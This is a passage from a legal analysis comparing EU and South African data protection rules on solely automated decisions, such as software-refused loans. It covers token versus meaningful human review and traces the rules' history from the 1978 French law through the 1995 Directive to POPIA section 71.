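# Solely automated and human-involved decisions in EU and South African data protection law

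## The two sets of rules and the decisions each one covers

Data protection law in the European Union and South Africa takes a two-prong approach to important decisions about people, with stricter rules for decisions that are solely automated. When software alone refuses someone a loan or a job, the organisation responsible must rely on one of a few grounds set by statute, give the person some account of how the system works, and allow them to respond. If a human takes a real part in the decision, only the general rules on the use of personal data apply.

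Rules on solely automated decisions are common outside the EU and South Africa too. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents and found that twenty prohibit or restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means. All twenty were enacted or proposed legislation, from countries including Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa.

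### One loan application, refused in three ways

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. The bank's software calculates a credit score from her income, debts and payment history, and the score falls below the bank's cut-off. She receives a letter refusing the loan. The steps between the score and the letter depend on how the bank has organised its work.

In an automatic refusal, the software compared the score with the cut-off and sent the letter without anyone at the bank looking at her application.

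In an unread refusal, a loan officer receives the applicant's score with a recommendation to decline and confirms it without opening the file, and the refusal letter goes out under the officer's name. The officer confirms 400 such recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each.

The officer re-examined one refusal and saw from the file that the low income figure came from parental leave that has since ended. The officer has the authority to approve a loan despite the score and sometimes does, but declined this one because the applicant's existing debts were still too high.

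The automatic refusal falls under the strict rules in both jurisdictions. The preamble to the EU law gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example, and the South African provision lists creditworthiness among the things a profile may describe. The re-examined refusal falls under the general rules. According to the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), a decision is not solely automated if a human reviews what is in effect a recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding. The guidelines were issued by the Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's national data protection regulators until 2018.

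A refusal that an officer passes on without reading is a hard case, although the European answer is clear enough in principle. The regulators wrote that a controller "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", so the strict rules still apply when an officer routinely passes on the software's result without influencing it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) drew the same line in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe. Under that reading, the strict provision does not apply when a bank employee denies a loan on a computer's recommendation, as long as the employee is not rubber-stamping it. The usual terms are token review, for approval that exists on paper but does not affect the result, and meaningful human involvement, for review by someone who has the authority, competence and information to change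 the result and actually uses them.

The principle is hard to apply because the applicant gets much the same letter whether or not the officer read her file, and the bank holds the evidence that would show the difference (time spent per file, the officer's instructions, how often officers overrule the score). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the level of human involvement the law requires remains unclear, and that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision. Even the bank's own figures may not settle the question. An officer who reads every file carefully may still agree with the score nearly every time because the score is usually a fair guide, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether the officer read the files. Many cases also fall in between, such as an officer who opens one file in twenty, or one who reads carefully in the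 morning and accepts the scores without reading in the afternoon.

The bank has a reason to prefer ambiguity here, since a quick click by an employee may be enough to avoid the stricter duties. An applicant whose refusal an employee approved without reading can end up worse off than one whom the software refused openly. In the EU, the openly automated refusal at least triggers a right to have a human look at the case. If nobody challenges the bank's claim that a human made the unread decision, the applicant gets no real human attention before the refusal letter and no right to demand it afterwards.

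The regulators' example also used an online loan, but with only two versions. In one, a human decides on the basis of an automatically produced profile. In the other, an algorithm decides and delivers the result without prior and meaningful human assessment. Privacy International (2017), a campaigning organisation that commented on the draft, welcomed the warning about fabricated involvement but asked the regulators to strengthen the guidance on this distinction. The distinction matters because many systems fall between the two versions. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, observes that much automated decision-making in practice supplements human judgment, and that such systems appear to escape the prohibition.

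### The two statutes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since May 2018. It covers nearly all handling of personal data by companies and public bodies, while separate legislation covers the police and criminal justice. Most of its rules apply equally whether the data are used in a machine's decision or a person's. The exception is Article 22, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects. It is worded as a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, but the Working Party reads it as a prohibition, which protects people whether or not they invoke it. Amendments to the GDPR are under negotiation, and in October 2026 the member states settled their position for talks with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize Digital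 Omnibus negotiating stance*).

South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013), known as POPIA, gives effect to the constitutional right to privacy. Parliament passed it three years before the EU adopted the GDPR, but most of it, including the rule on automated decisions, came into force only on 1 July 2020. The Act sets eight conditions for the lawful use of personal information, including accountability, information quality and openness, and it established an Information Regulator to supervise compliance. Section 71 is the counterpart of Article 22, but it is narrower in one respect because it covers only automated processing that is meant to produce a profile of the person.

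Neither law defines "solely", the word that separates automated decisions from those with human involvement. Guidelines from the European regulators partly explain the term, but they have no authority in South Africa.

### Who and what the rules cover

The *data subject* is the person whose data someone processes, here the loan applicant. Under the GDPR this is always a human being, so a company cannot rely on Article 22. POPIA extends the term, where applicable, to companies and other legal persons, so a small company refused an overdraft by software could in principle rely on section 71.

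The *controller*, called the *responsible party* in POPIA, is whoever decides why and how to process the data. In all three versions of the example, the bank is the controller. Neither the loan officer nor a firm that only runs the software on the bank's instructions takes over that role, and the bank cannot shift its duties to either of them.

*Profiling* is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as creditworthiness, health or performance at work. Profiling and automated decision-making can each occur without the other. The Working Party gives the example of a speeding fine based purely on a camera's evidence, which is an automated decision without profiling. If the size of the fine depended on the driver's habits as monitored over time, the decision would involve profiling. Conversely, the credit score in the loan example is profiling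 even when an officer studies the file carefully before deciding, although what the officer does can change which rules govern the refusal.

The strict rules also apply only to decisions with sufficiently serious effects. A *legal effect* is a change in someone's legal rights or status, such as the cancellation of a contract, the denial of a housing benefit or a refusal of citizenship. The GDPR also covers effects that are *similarly significant*. The Working Party suggests that decisions on credit, jobs, health services and university admission could have such effects. Most targeted advertising does not, but the Working Party made an exception for cases such as repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone known to be in financial trouble. POPIA's equivalent is a decision that has legal consequences or affects the data subject "to a substantial degree". Credit is a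 useful example partly because a loan refusal will normally meet the threshold under either statute, leaving only the human's involvement in dispute.

### What the strict rules add

The general rules apply to every decision that uses personal data, and the strict rules also apply when the decision is solely automated. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank that reviewed European case law on automated decisions, stressed that controllers must be fair and transparent and have a lawful ground whether or not Article 22 applies.

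| | GDPR | POPIA |
|---|---|---|
| **Every decision** | | |
| Lawful basis | One of six grounds (Article 6) | One of six grounds (section 11) |
| Accuracy | Article 5 | Section 16 |
| Access to one's data | Article 15 | Section 23 |
| Correction | Article 16 | Section 24 |
| Objection | Article 21, on some grounds only | Section 11(3), on some grounds only |
| **Solely automated decisions with serious effects** | | |
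| Exceptions that permit them | Necessary for a contract; authorised by law; explicit consent | Connected with a contract, on conditions; governed by a law or code of conduct |
| Information about the logic | Meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences | Enough about the underlying logic to let the person respond |
| Chance to contest | Human intervention, a hearing for the person's views, a right to contest | An opportunity to make representations |

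The table's rows on exceptions and contesting are slightly simplified. Where a specific law authorises the automated decision, that law (or, in South Africa, a code of conduct) must provide the safeguards, which may differ from those in the table. Consent can justify a solely automated decision in the EU but is not among the South African exceptions. South Africa's section 71, unlike the EU rules, also contains no express right to have a human reconsider the case.

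The short list of exceptions limits how a bank can justify solely automated decisions. Under the GDPR's general rules, a controller may rely on its own "legitimate interests" if the data subject's interests do not override them, a flexible ground that suits many commercial purposes. The Working Party considers that this ground cannot justify processing that falls within Article 22. A bank that refuses loans automatically would probably rely on the contract exception instead, and would have to show that automation is necessary. According to the guidelines, automation is not necessary if another effective method would intrude less on privacy.

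### What the general rules leave to the applicant

After a refusal has been re-examined, the applicant can still ask the bank what data it holds on her. In the Working Party's reading, that includes the score as well as the figures that went into it, and she can ask the bank to correct both. If the bank's records still show a debt that she repaid last year, the bank must correct them. POPIA also requires a responsible party that has used a record to make a decision about someone to keep it long enough for that person to have a reasonable opportunity to request access, whether a person or a program made the decision.

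She has no way to reopen the refusal itself. The general rules in both statutes concern the data, so they give her a right to an accurate record but not to a new decision. A bank that corrects her record has complied with those rules even if it leaves the refusal in place, and she may have to apply again.

The right to object is of limited help to a loan applicant. Except for marketing, the GDPR grants it only when the controller relies on a public task or on legitimate interests. A bank that assesses a loan at the applicant's request can usually rely on the contract ground instead, because the assessment is a step taken before entering into a contract, and the right then does not apply. POPIA has a similar restriction. Even where the right applies, a successful objection stops the processing, while the applicant wants the bank to process her application properly.

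The classification therefore matters most in practice to someone who thinks the data were right but the judgment was wrong. A controller that passes off token review as a human decision still has its general duties, but avoids those that would let that person contest the decision.

### Three separate questions

A person can accept one part of this scheme and reject another, but people who argue about it often fail to separate questions that need different kinds of evidence.

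One question is why a legislature would divide decisions this way. The applicant presumably cares whether the refusal was fair, and a faulty score can hurt her in all three versions. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many discrimination risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions, because people tend to follow a computer's advice (automation bias) and may use it to reduce their own responsibility. The reasons for singling out solely automated decisions go back to a French statute of 1978 and have to be judged partly against the computers and bureaucracies of that time.

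The line between solely automated and human-involved decisions depends on legal interpretation of how much an officer must do and which step in a chain of scores and approvals counts as the decision. In the loan example, the bank computes its own score. If a separate agency supplies the score, that score may itself be the decision, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

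Whether the division works is mostly an empirical question. *The European Union general data protection regulation* says that a similar provision in the GDPR's predecessor remained a "dead letter", and a rule that regulators and courts seldom apply protects few people, however well it is worded. Even with enforcement, relaxing the rules when a human takes part makes sense only if officers who do open the file notice when the score is wrong.

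## Why the first laws singled out decisions by machine alone, 1978 to 1995

The rule on solely automated decisions began in France. Under Article 2 of the French data protection law of 6 January 1978, courts could not base a judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public authorities and private organisations could use a profile to make such a judgment, but not as the "seul fondement" (only basis) of a decision. The wording comes from the final text of December 1977, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). The law took full effect on 1 January 1980, according to the *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980) of the CNIL, the data protection authority that the law created.

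### A stricter rule for courts

The French article accepted human involvement as a remedy in the bank but not in the courtroom. A judge could not rely on a program's rating of a defendant as dangerous, even after hearing the defendant and reading the whole file. A loan officer could use a credit score to refuse a loan, as long as the refusal also rested on something else.

The drafters therefore knew how to restrict computer-assisted decisions, and chose to do so only for courts. If they had believed that a profile becomes harmless once a person also looks at the case, they would have let judges use one too. The difference was deliberate. The Senate's version of 17 November 1977, *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (Sénat, 1977), already had both thresholds. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) kept both forty years later, when the French parliament was adapting the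 law to the GDPR.

A likely reason for the difference is the number of cases. Judges take cases one at a time, hear the parties and give reasons, so a ban on profiles has little effect on their work. It would be more disruptive in offices that deal with millions of people. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975), the expert body whose report preceded the law, found that the tax authority's identification file covered 14 million taxpayers at the start of 1974. The local health insurance funds had 10 million people in their automated files and expected 30 million.

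Article 3 of the same law went further than Article 2 in one respect. It gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when someone invoked the results against them. The article does not contain the word "only", so its wording allowed an applicant to ask how the bank's software had arrived at her score even if an officer had studied the file before refusing her.

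### What the French experts feared

The French president had set up the commission in November 1974, after a public outcry over SAFARI, a plan to use a single identification number across all government files. Its members looked for actual harm from computing and found little. For instance, private agencies were already telling employers which workers to distrust, but did not yet use automated files to do it. The members recommended acting anyway, because computing was spreading quickly (the number of computers in public administration had more than doubled between 1970 and 1974) and most safeguards would take time to work.

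One of their worries was the computer's reputation for never making mistakes. A computer can detect contradictions in the data, they wrote, but it cannot be astonished by a biased or unjust conclusion. Its results would still carry authority, which the people who used it would generally have an interest in invoking. Communist senators expressed a related fear in a bill they tabled in the Sénat in October 1977, warning that computing alone could produce a stereotyped picture of a person, contrary to what he really was.

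The Commission Informatique et libertés answered with something close to the two-prong approach. People could use a computer to inform and prepare a decision, provided that they exercised their own judgment before deciding. The Commission considered it an abdication to leave the appraisal of human situations entirely to the machine. Article 2 enacted only part of this. It prohibited reliance on the profile alone but did not require the official or manager to exercise any particular degree of judgment, so on a literal reading any second ground for the decision would satisfy it.

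### From the French law to the Directive

The European Commission proposed EU-wide legislation in 1990 because it feared that diverging national data protection laws would hinder the internal market, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation*. Few countries then had a rule on automated decisions. Portugal adopted one in 1991 and Spain in 1992. The European rule exists because France insisted on it, according to Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*.

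The rule went through two drafts before the EU adopted Directive 95/46/EC, the Data Protection Directive, in 1995. A directive requires member states to pass matching national laws. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), the first close study of the adopted rule covered in this report, quotes both drafts alongside the French law.

| Text | Decisions covered | Effect on the person | Role of the automated processing | Subject of the processing |
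|---|---|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 (courts) | Court decisions that judge human behaviour | No threshold | Any basis | Profile or personality |
| French law, 1978 (others) | Administrative or private decisions that judge human behaviour | No threshold | Only basis | Profile or personality |
| Proposal of 1990, Article 14(2) | Administrative or private decisions that assess conduct | No threshold | Sole basis | Profile or personality |
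| Amended proposal of 1992, Article 16(1) | Administrative or private decisions | Adverse | Sole basis | Personality profile |
| Directive of 1995, Article 15(1) | Any decision | Legal or significant | Sole basis | "Certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness |

The 1990 draft is nearly a translation of the French rule for administrations and companies. It left out the stricter rule for courts, so the European texts from 1990 onward treated human involvement as sufficient everywhere.

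The European Commission explained that under the 1992 draft, computers could assist a decision, but "human judgement must have its place". An employer, for example, could not reject a job-seeker solely because of the results of a computerised psychological test, or rank applicants on such a test alone. The rule did not cover a cash machine refusing money to a customer over the credit limit, because this involved no evaluation of personality. Lenders could approve loans by automatic scoring, but if the score was negative they had to protect the applicant, for instance by delaying the answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

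### What Article 15 required

Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The decision had to have legal effects for the person or affect them significantly, and it had to rest solely on automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, reliability or conduct.

The word "solely" needed interpretation from the start, because humans write every program and the article would never apply if the word were read strictly. Bygrave proposed a more practical test, under which a decision is solely automated when "a person fails to actively exercise any real influence on the outcome". A decision sent out under an employee's name would still count if nobody had first actively assessed the computer's result. Much of the later law on token review follows the same reasoning.

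There were two main exceptions. A solely automated decision was lawful in connection with a contract if the organisation granted what the person had asked for or had suitable safeguards, such as a way for the person to give their view. It was also lawful if a statute authorised it and laid down safeguards. Consent was not an exception. A further derogation, for journalism and art, hardly mattered in practice. Bygrave argued that a chance to comment had value only if it came before the final decision and those responsible took the comments into account.

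Article 12 gave people a right to know the logic involved in automated processing of their data, "at least" where Article 15 applied. An organisation must understand its logic before it can explain it, so Bygrave inferred a duty to keep records showing at least which categories of data the system used and what role they played. The preamble protected trade secrets, but organisations could not use them to refuse all information. Article 12 was weaker than Article 3 of the French law because it entitled people to know the logic but not to contest it, and because member states could choose whether to extend the right to computer-assisted decisions.

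The Directive also left open how strong the main right would be. Belgium turned it into a prohibition. Norway, which is outside the EU but follows much of its law, let people invoke it, so automated decisions could go ahead until somebody objected. On Bygrave's reading, even after a successful objection, the organisation had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them.

### Do the reasons justify the line?

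These documents and Bygrave's analysis contain five reasons for singling out solely automated decisions, but not all of them support treating decisions with some human involvement differently.

Concern for human dignity best supports singling out decisions made by machine alone. Bygrave had argued in earlier work with a co-author that the objection to automated decisions goes beyond machine error and ultimately rests on this concern. He thought the insult of being judged by a machine might even count as a significant effect in itself, at least where the person had no reason to expect it. This objection applies to an accurate program as much as to a faulty one, and loses much of its force once a human has considered the case. But Article 15 did not follow this reasoning consistently. An employer could hire someone purely on an automated personality test, because the applicant had received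 the contract they asked for, even though they might find the test as demeaning as those who failed it did.

Arguments about power apply to decisions with human involvement as well as to those made by machine alone. The French experts pointed out that computing was expensive and mainly served the state, banks, insurers and other large organisations. They gave the example of a business owner refused credit through a program he did not know, based on data he had not been able to check. In 1990 the European Commission wrote that the use of extensive profiles by powerful institutions "deprives the individual of the capacity to influence decision-making processes" if they decide solely on the person's "data shadow", the image created by their records. That concern is serious, but a loan officer works for the bank, so having one read the file does not give the applicant any more power. The applicant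 may also know no more about the program than before.

Another reason for the rule was to give people a chance to argue their case before someone who could change the result. The Commission said its 1990 draft was meant to protect a person's interest in taking part in important decisions about them. Unlike a scoring program of that period, a loan officer could listen to an applicant's explanation about parental leave. But an officer could also refuse a loan without ever speaking to the applicant. Article 15 mentioned the chance to be heard only as a safeguard for solely automated decisions, so an applicant could not claim it under that article if an officer had read the file without speaking to them.

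The argument from responsibility fits the rule least well. In its 1992 memorandum, which Bygrave quotes, the Commission warned that a computer's output looks objective and beyond dispute, so the person deciding "may attach too much weight" to it and give up their own responsibility. That danger arises when a person has influence over the decision and uses it badly, but Article 15 applies only when nobody has had any real influence on the result.

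The two overlap only when the person defers completely. An officer might open the file, notice the parental leave, assume that the software has already allowed for it and confirm the refusal. The officer has assessed the case, so the decision is human-involved and Article 15 does not apply, yet the outcome still results from the software's error. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on earlier work, lists lack of time, skill and background information among the reasons why people approve a computer's decision without question. Requiring a human to take part removes none of these reasons. The incentive to add an employee's quick click could even lead to more of the decisions that worried the Commission.

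The rule can be partly defended. The weight an officer gives to a score is a matter of degree, and no regulator can measure it. Whether the officer considered anything else is a simpler question, though the answer may be hard to prove. Complete deference to the score is also the worst case, because nobody has exercised any judgment they could answer for. For other decisions, the Directive still required organisations to process data fairly and allowed people to object on "compelling legitimate grounds", although Bygrave considered the right to object relatively weak.

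The remaining reason is the burden that a broader rule would have imposed. The Commission Informatique et libertés did not want to burden harmless uses of computers, such as payroll, where software applies precise rules to objective data. Its members were writing about regulation in general, but their concern applies with more force to a restriction on every decision that a computer had helped to prepare, which by 1995 would have covered much of the work of banks, insurers and welfare offices. However, they also doubted that the computerised phases of an operation could be separated from the rest, and said that the attempt would lead to absurdities. They warned too that rules confined to computerised processing would encourage people to get round them by other means. Both warnings apply fairly directly to a rule that depends on whether an employee took part.

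Cost is a good reason not to prohibit computer-assisted decisions, but a much weaker reason to withhold an explanation or a chance to reply, which are cheaper to provide. The French law had already granted the right to know and contest the reasoning, whether or not the computer had acted alone. The French experts had gone further for computer models used in planning and policy. They observed that the official in charge usually cannot analyse such a model and has only common sense with which to challenge it, so the specialists who built it tend to acquire the real power. When decisions affecting liberties relied on such models, the experts wanted those responsible to disclose this and to answer questions from experts chosen by the supervisory body. By 1995 there were ways to regulate computer-assisted decisions without treating them like solely automated ones, but the Directive did not require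 member states to use them.

### Why Article 15 was little used

Researchers in FIDIS, a European network that studied identity and profiling, looked for case law on Article 15 and found none. Cases under national versions of the rule were rare. In one of them, a German court ruled in 2014 on a dispute about credit scores and interpreted the rule narrowly.

Bygrave had explained early on why this was likely. He called the right a "house of cards" because it depended on many conditions, each ambiguous, and failed if any one was missing. There was also little authoritative guidance on what the conditions meant.

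Bygrave's examples show how easily a case could fall outside the article. When a bank's computer refuses a withdrawal, it has not evaluated the customer as a person if the reason is an empty account, but it has if the reason is an automated analysis of payment history. A pension decision based only on income and assets is less clear. Bygrave thought there were solid grounds for including it, while a Norwegian official report had taken the opposite view. An advertisement chosen by software would normally be too trivial to be covered, but perhaps not if the software offered some visitors higher prices than others.

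The contract exception excluded more cases. Bygrave imagined an automated service that offers a customer a loan on poor terms because the program ignores relevant facts about the customer's life. A person might have offered a larger loan on better terms. The exception could still apply because the customer received a loan, and since nothing looks wrong, the customer has no reason to complain.

Besides being limited by its wording, the article had few cases to apply to. Bygrave wrote in 2000 that fully automated decisions of this kind still seemed far from widespread, although computers often helped set credit ratings, insurance premiums and welfare entitlements. He expected the article to matter more against private companies, because citizens in many countries could already appeal public bodies' automated decisions under administrative law.

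The Directive as a whole was also weakly enforced, so a company had little to lose by ignoring a rule of uncertain scope. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation*, the fines large data companies faced were often smaller than a junior engineer's yearly pay. In 2017 the French authority fined Facebook €150,000 for tracking users, which was still the maximum it could impose.

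It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributed. The rule may have had an effect despite the lack of cases, because some organisations may have kept staff in their procedures to avoid falling under it. But without more cases, courts had hardly considered what "solely" meant by the time the EU began to replace the Directive.

Bygrave still thought the principle important enough to belong in most, if not all, future data protection laws, but he doubted that it would spread. The "safe harbor" agreement of 2000, which set conditions for sending personal data from the EU to the United States, left it out, as did new private-sector privacy legislation in Canada and Australia. The Article 29 Working Party treated it as an additional principle for certain types of processing, not as one of the basic principles that a country outside the EU needed to receive European data. Bygrave concluded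 that the EU would probably not require other countries to adopt it.

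## How South Africa wrote the European rule into its own law, 2003 to 2013

South Africa's rule on automated decisions came out of a general inquiry into privacy. In January 2000 a parliamentary committee reporting on an access-to-information bill noted that the bill covered who could see personal records but not people's control over them or their correction. The committee asked the justice minister for separate privacy legislation. The South African Law Reform Commission, a statutory body that recommends changes to the law, took up the inquiry that November as Project 124, according to its issue paper, *Privacy and Data Protection* (2003).

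The law professor Johann Neethling, who led the project, had wanted such a law since the 1970s. In *Features of the Protection of Personal Information Bill, 2009*, Neethling recalls a doctoral thesis that called it urgently necessary, for companies as well as individuals, and a 1979 lecture that repeated the call with reference to credit bureaux.

The Law Reform Commission published a first draft of the rule in a discussion paper, *Privacy and Data Protection* (2005), and revised it in a final report with the same title (2009). The Bill reached Parliament in August 2009. The National Assembly passed it on 11 September 2012 with only the Inkatha Freedom Party voting against, according to the South African Human Rights Commission's *Protection of Personal Information Bill* (2012). The upper house's Select Committee on Security and Constitutional Development (2013) agreed to it with amendments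 the following June, and the President signed it in November 2013.

### Trade with Europe

The Law Reform Commission's most prominent reason for following the 1995 Directive was trade. The Directive allowed personal data to leave the EU only for countries with an "adequate level of protection", so a country without a suitable law risked losing business that depended on European data. The Commission made adequacy an explicit objective of its bill. Its most immediate example was the 2010 football World Cup. South African border authorities would need passengers' details before flights landed, and airlines could not supply them until South Africa could guarantee adequate protection. The Mail & Guardian's *New information protection law on the cards* (2009) reported the same argument when the draft came out. Parliament finished its work in 2013, three years after the tournament.

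Another, less commercial reason the issue paper started from the Directive and other international instruments was that they contained clear basic principles and already served as models elsewhere. But politicians kept using the trade argument. A speaker repeated it in the 2012 National Assembly debate, according to the transcript in the People's Assembly's *Protection of Personal Information Bill*.

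Trade explains why South Africa wanted a European-style data protection law, but not why that law had to include a rule on automated decisions. The Law Reform Commission listed Canada among the countries without such a rule, and reported that the EU had accepted Canada's private-sector statute as adequate in 2001. Bygrave had been right that the EU would not require other countries to adopt the rule. South Africa could probably have left it out and still applied for recognition, so the provision needs a separate justification.

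### The case for the rule

The Law Reform Commission took most of its justification from Bygrave's *Minding the machine*, often following its wording closely. It repeated the European concerns about dignity, people's loss of influence over decisions and uncritical acceptance of a computer's output.

The Law Reform Commission also expected a change in where the data came from. Organisations had mostly assessed people on information collected from them for that purpose. As companies linked their databases, they would rely more on information that third parties already held, until a computer could decide without any contribution from the person concerned. A loan applicant knows what she told the bank, but may not know what a credit bureau told it. That is a good argument for giving her information and a chance to respond, and it applies equally when a loan officer reads the bureau's report.

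Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, adds a reason that, unlike the others, is specific to South Africa. In a country with extreme inequality, automated systems for credit, hiring and welfare could reproduce historical patterns of exclusion. Like the other reasons, this concern applies whether or not an employee confirms the result.

The rule would probably not cover the most alarming example of profiling in the Law Reform Commission's report. In that example, a security agency knows that someone buys large quantities of halaal meat around Muslim feast days, has bought books on terrorist tactics and has looked up how to get an American visa. The agency draws conclusions that may be wrong, but an analyst would presumably draw them, so any decision would not be solely automated. The Act also exempts public bodies' national security work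 to the extent that other legislation contains adequate safeguards.

The public consultation did little to clarify the human's role in decisions. Comments on profiling were mostly about consent. The Internet Service Providers' Association wanted organisations to obtain consent because cookies and IP addresses could be traced to a customer. The Credit Bureau Association wanted to calculate credit scores with people's knowledge but without their consent, and life insurers argued that they could not assess risk without profiling.

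The comments on automated decisions came from banks. Nedbank pointed out that all banks profile their clients and that the clause would cover many of their automated processes. The banks wanted to keep scoring, "whether automated or manual", with restrictions to prevent abuse, and called for codes of conduct. They also worried about how the bill would affect their use of old account data to build score cards and to decide whether to raise a customer's credit limit. None of these comments, as the Law Reform Commission reported them, dealt with how much an employee would have to do for a decision to fall outside the clause.

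The final report recommended a "prohibition of unreasonable automated decision making". The word "unreasonable" appears in neither the draft clause nor the Act, but it reflects the report's general view that unreasonably collecting information about someone may infringe their privacy. The exceptions to the prohibition seem to replace the word by allowing automated decisions where, in the Law Reform Commission's view, the data subject's legitimate interests are clearly protected.

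### How the text changed

The 2005 draft began with the words "no one may be subject to a decision". The Directive had required member states to grant a "right" not to be subject to one. The South African wording follows an English translation of article 42 of the Dutch Personal Data Protection Act of 2000 almost word for word. The discussion paper cites the Dutch law as a foreign example. The drafters' main addition was to let a code of conduct, as well as a law, permit automated decisions.

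Under the 2005 draft, an organisation that used any of the exceptions had to tell the data subject about the logic of the processing, even if it was a bank that had approved the loan or an agency acting under a law. The 2009 draft kept this duty only for contract decisions in which the organisation had not given the person what they asked for, but it required the information to be sufficient for the person to make representations. The Law Reform Commission presented the new clause as confirming its original proposals and gave no reason for the change.

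The description of a profile also changed between the 2009 draft and the Act. Both drafts covered profiles of a person's "personality or personal habits", which hardly fits a company. The Act refers instead to a profile of "such person" and lists performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability, location, health, personal preferences and conduct. The pronouns show that the drafters had companies in mind, because the Act uses "his or her" for performance at work but "his, her or its" for creditworthiness. This fits the original concern with credit bureaux, since the Law Reform Commission had noted that the data held on companies concerned their creditworthiness in particular.

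Location, health and personal preferences are not in the Directive's list, but they are in the GDPR's definition of profiling. The additions in the South African Bill may have come from the European Commission's proposal for the GDPR, published in January 2012 while the Bill was still in committee.

### What section 71 covers

Section 71(1) applies when a decision has serious enough effects and rests solely on automated processing that was meant to produce a profile. If any of these elements is missing, only the general rules apply. The Act defines neither "decision" nor "profile". For the section on its general scope only, it defines "automated means" very broadly, as equipment that can operate automatically on instructions to process information.

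The decision must have legal consequences or affect the data subject "to a substantial degree". According to Novazi, no South African court has interpreted that phrase, and it is unclear whether the test is the person's own view of the effect or an outside standard. A small loan can matter far more to one applicant than to another. An outside standard would be easier for a bank to apply in advance, but it could miss hardship the bank could not see.

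Novazi also treats the listed traits as a possible guide to which effects are substantial, but in the text the list describes the profile rather than the effect. If a shop's software profiled a customer's preferences only to choose which coupon to print, the effect would be trivial, even though personal preferences are on the list. The word "including" before the list also suggests that other traits can count.

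The section applies only if the processing is the sole basis of the decision. Novazi worries that organisations could escape it by having someone rubber-stamp the result, but the text does not require that result to fall outside the section. South Africa's Act must be interpreted in a way that gives effect to its purposes, which include safeguarding privacy, and it aims to regulate "in harmony with international standards". *Minding the machine*, the article on which the Law Reform Commission relied heavily, proposed asking whether anyone had exercised real influence on the outcome. The Commission did not adopt that test in its discussion of the rule, but a court would have good grounds for using it and for disregarding token review.

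Because section 71 requires a profile, it excludes some important decisions. CIPIT (2024), a research centre in Nairobi, gives automated school allocation as a South African example of automated decision-making. If the software only ranked applications by distance from the school and date of arrival, it would probably not be intended to profile the children, even though location is a listed trait, and section 71 would not apply. Article 22 of the GDPR does not require profiling, so it could still cover the decision. The case for applying section 71 would be much stronger if the software predicted which children would do well at the school.

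### The exceptions

The contract exception covers decisions made in connection with the conclusion or execution of a contract, provided the organisation has either met the data subject's request or taken appropriate measures to protect their legitimate interests. When software refuses a loan, the bank has not met the applicant's request, so it must take protective measures to rely on the exception. If the software approves the loan, section 71 does not require an explanation or a hearing, even if the terms are poor. Unlike a bank in the EU, a South African bank does not have to show that automation is necessary for the contract.

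A solely automated decision is also lawful if it is "governed by a law or code of conduct" that specifies appropriate measures. The Directive required a law that authorised the decision. "Governed" may be a looser requirement, since a law can regulate lending decisions without authorising anyone to automate them. Allowing codes of conduct loosens the exception further, because under the Law Reform Commission's plan an industry could draw up its own code, subject to the regulator's oversight. Banks could therefore help to write, but not approve, the conditions for their own automated decisions.

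Public bodies have fewer options. An agency that refuses a social grant by software alone has no contract with the applicant, so it needs a law or a code. The applicant's consent can make it lawful to process the data under the general rules, but it can't make the automated decision lawful, because section 71 has no consent exception.

Some published summaries describe the GDPR's exceptions instead of South Africa's. CIPIT, summarising the South African, Ghanaian and Kenyan laws together, limits the contract exception to automation that is "necessary". Novazi includes "explicit consent" among the exceptions when discussing the right to object, although an earlier list in the same article omits it. That list also wrongly presents appropriate measures as a separate exception, which would let even the grants agency automate its refusals without any law or code, as long as it offered applicants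 information and a hearing. In the Act, appropriate measures are part of the contract exception, so an organisation with no existing or prospective contract cannot rely on them alone.

### Representations and information about the logic

When an organisation relies on the appropriate measures for a contract decision, section 71(3) requires it to give the data subject an opportunity to make representations about the decision and enough information about the logic of the processing to do so. A law or code that permits automated decisions can specify other measures.

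The right to make representations is weaker than it looks, because the section sets no deadline, imposes no duty to reply and does not require a human to read what the person has written. A bank could argue that it complied by feeding the applicant's comments into the program that had refused her. A court might well reject that argument, since an opportunity to be heard means little unless someone considers what the person says. But the applicant would have to persuade the court to read that requirement into the section, whereas the GDPR gives her an express right to human intervention.

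The duty to provide information is more demanding. How much the bank must disclose depends on what the applicant needs to respond. Suppose the low income figure in her file came from parental leave that has since ended. A notice that the bank considers income, debts and payment history would not help her find the mistake. If the bank told her which income figure the software used and how much it lowered the score, she could explain that the figure was out of date. Novazi notes that the Act contains no explicit right to an explanation and recommends adding one, but in a case like this the existing wording already supports a fairly specific account of why the bank refused the applicant.

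Section 71 also contains a drafting slip. Subsection (1) protects "him, her or it", but the duty to provide information refers only to information relating to "him or her". A company refused credit should still be entitled to the information, because the duty is owed to a "data subject", a term that includes companies where applicable.

The table compares the South African section with the provision it followed and with the one that replaced that provision in the EU.

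| | Directive, Article 15 (1995) | POPIA, section 71 (2013) | GDPR, Article 22 (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
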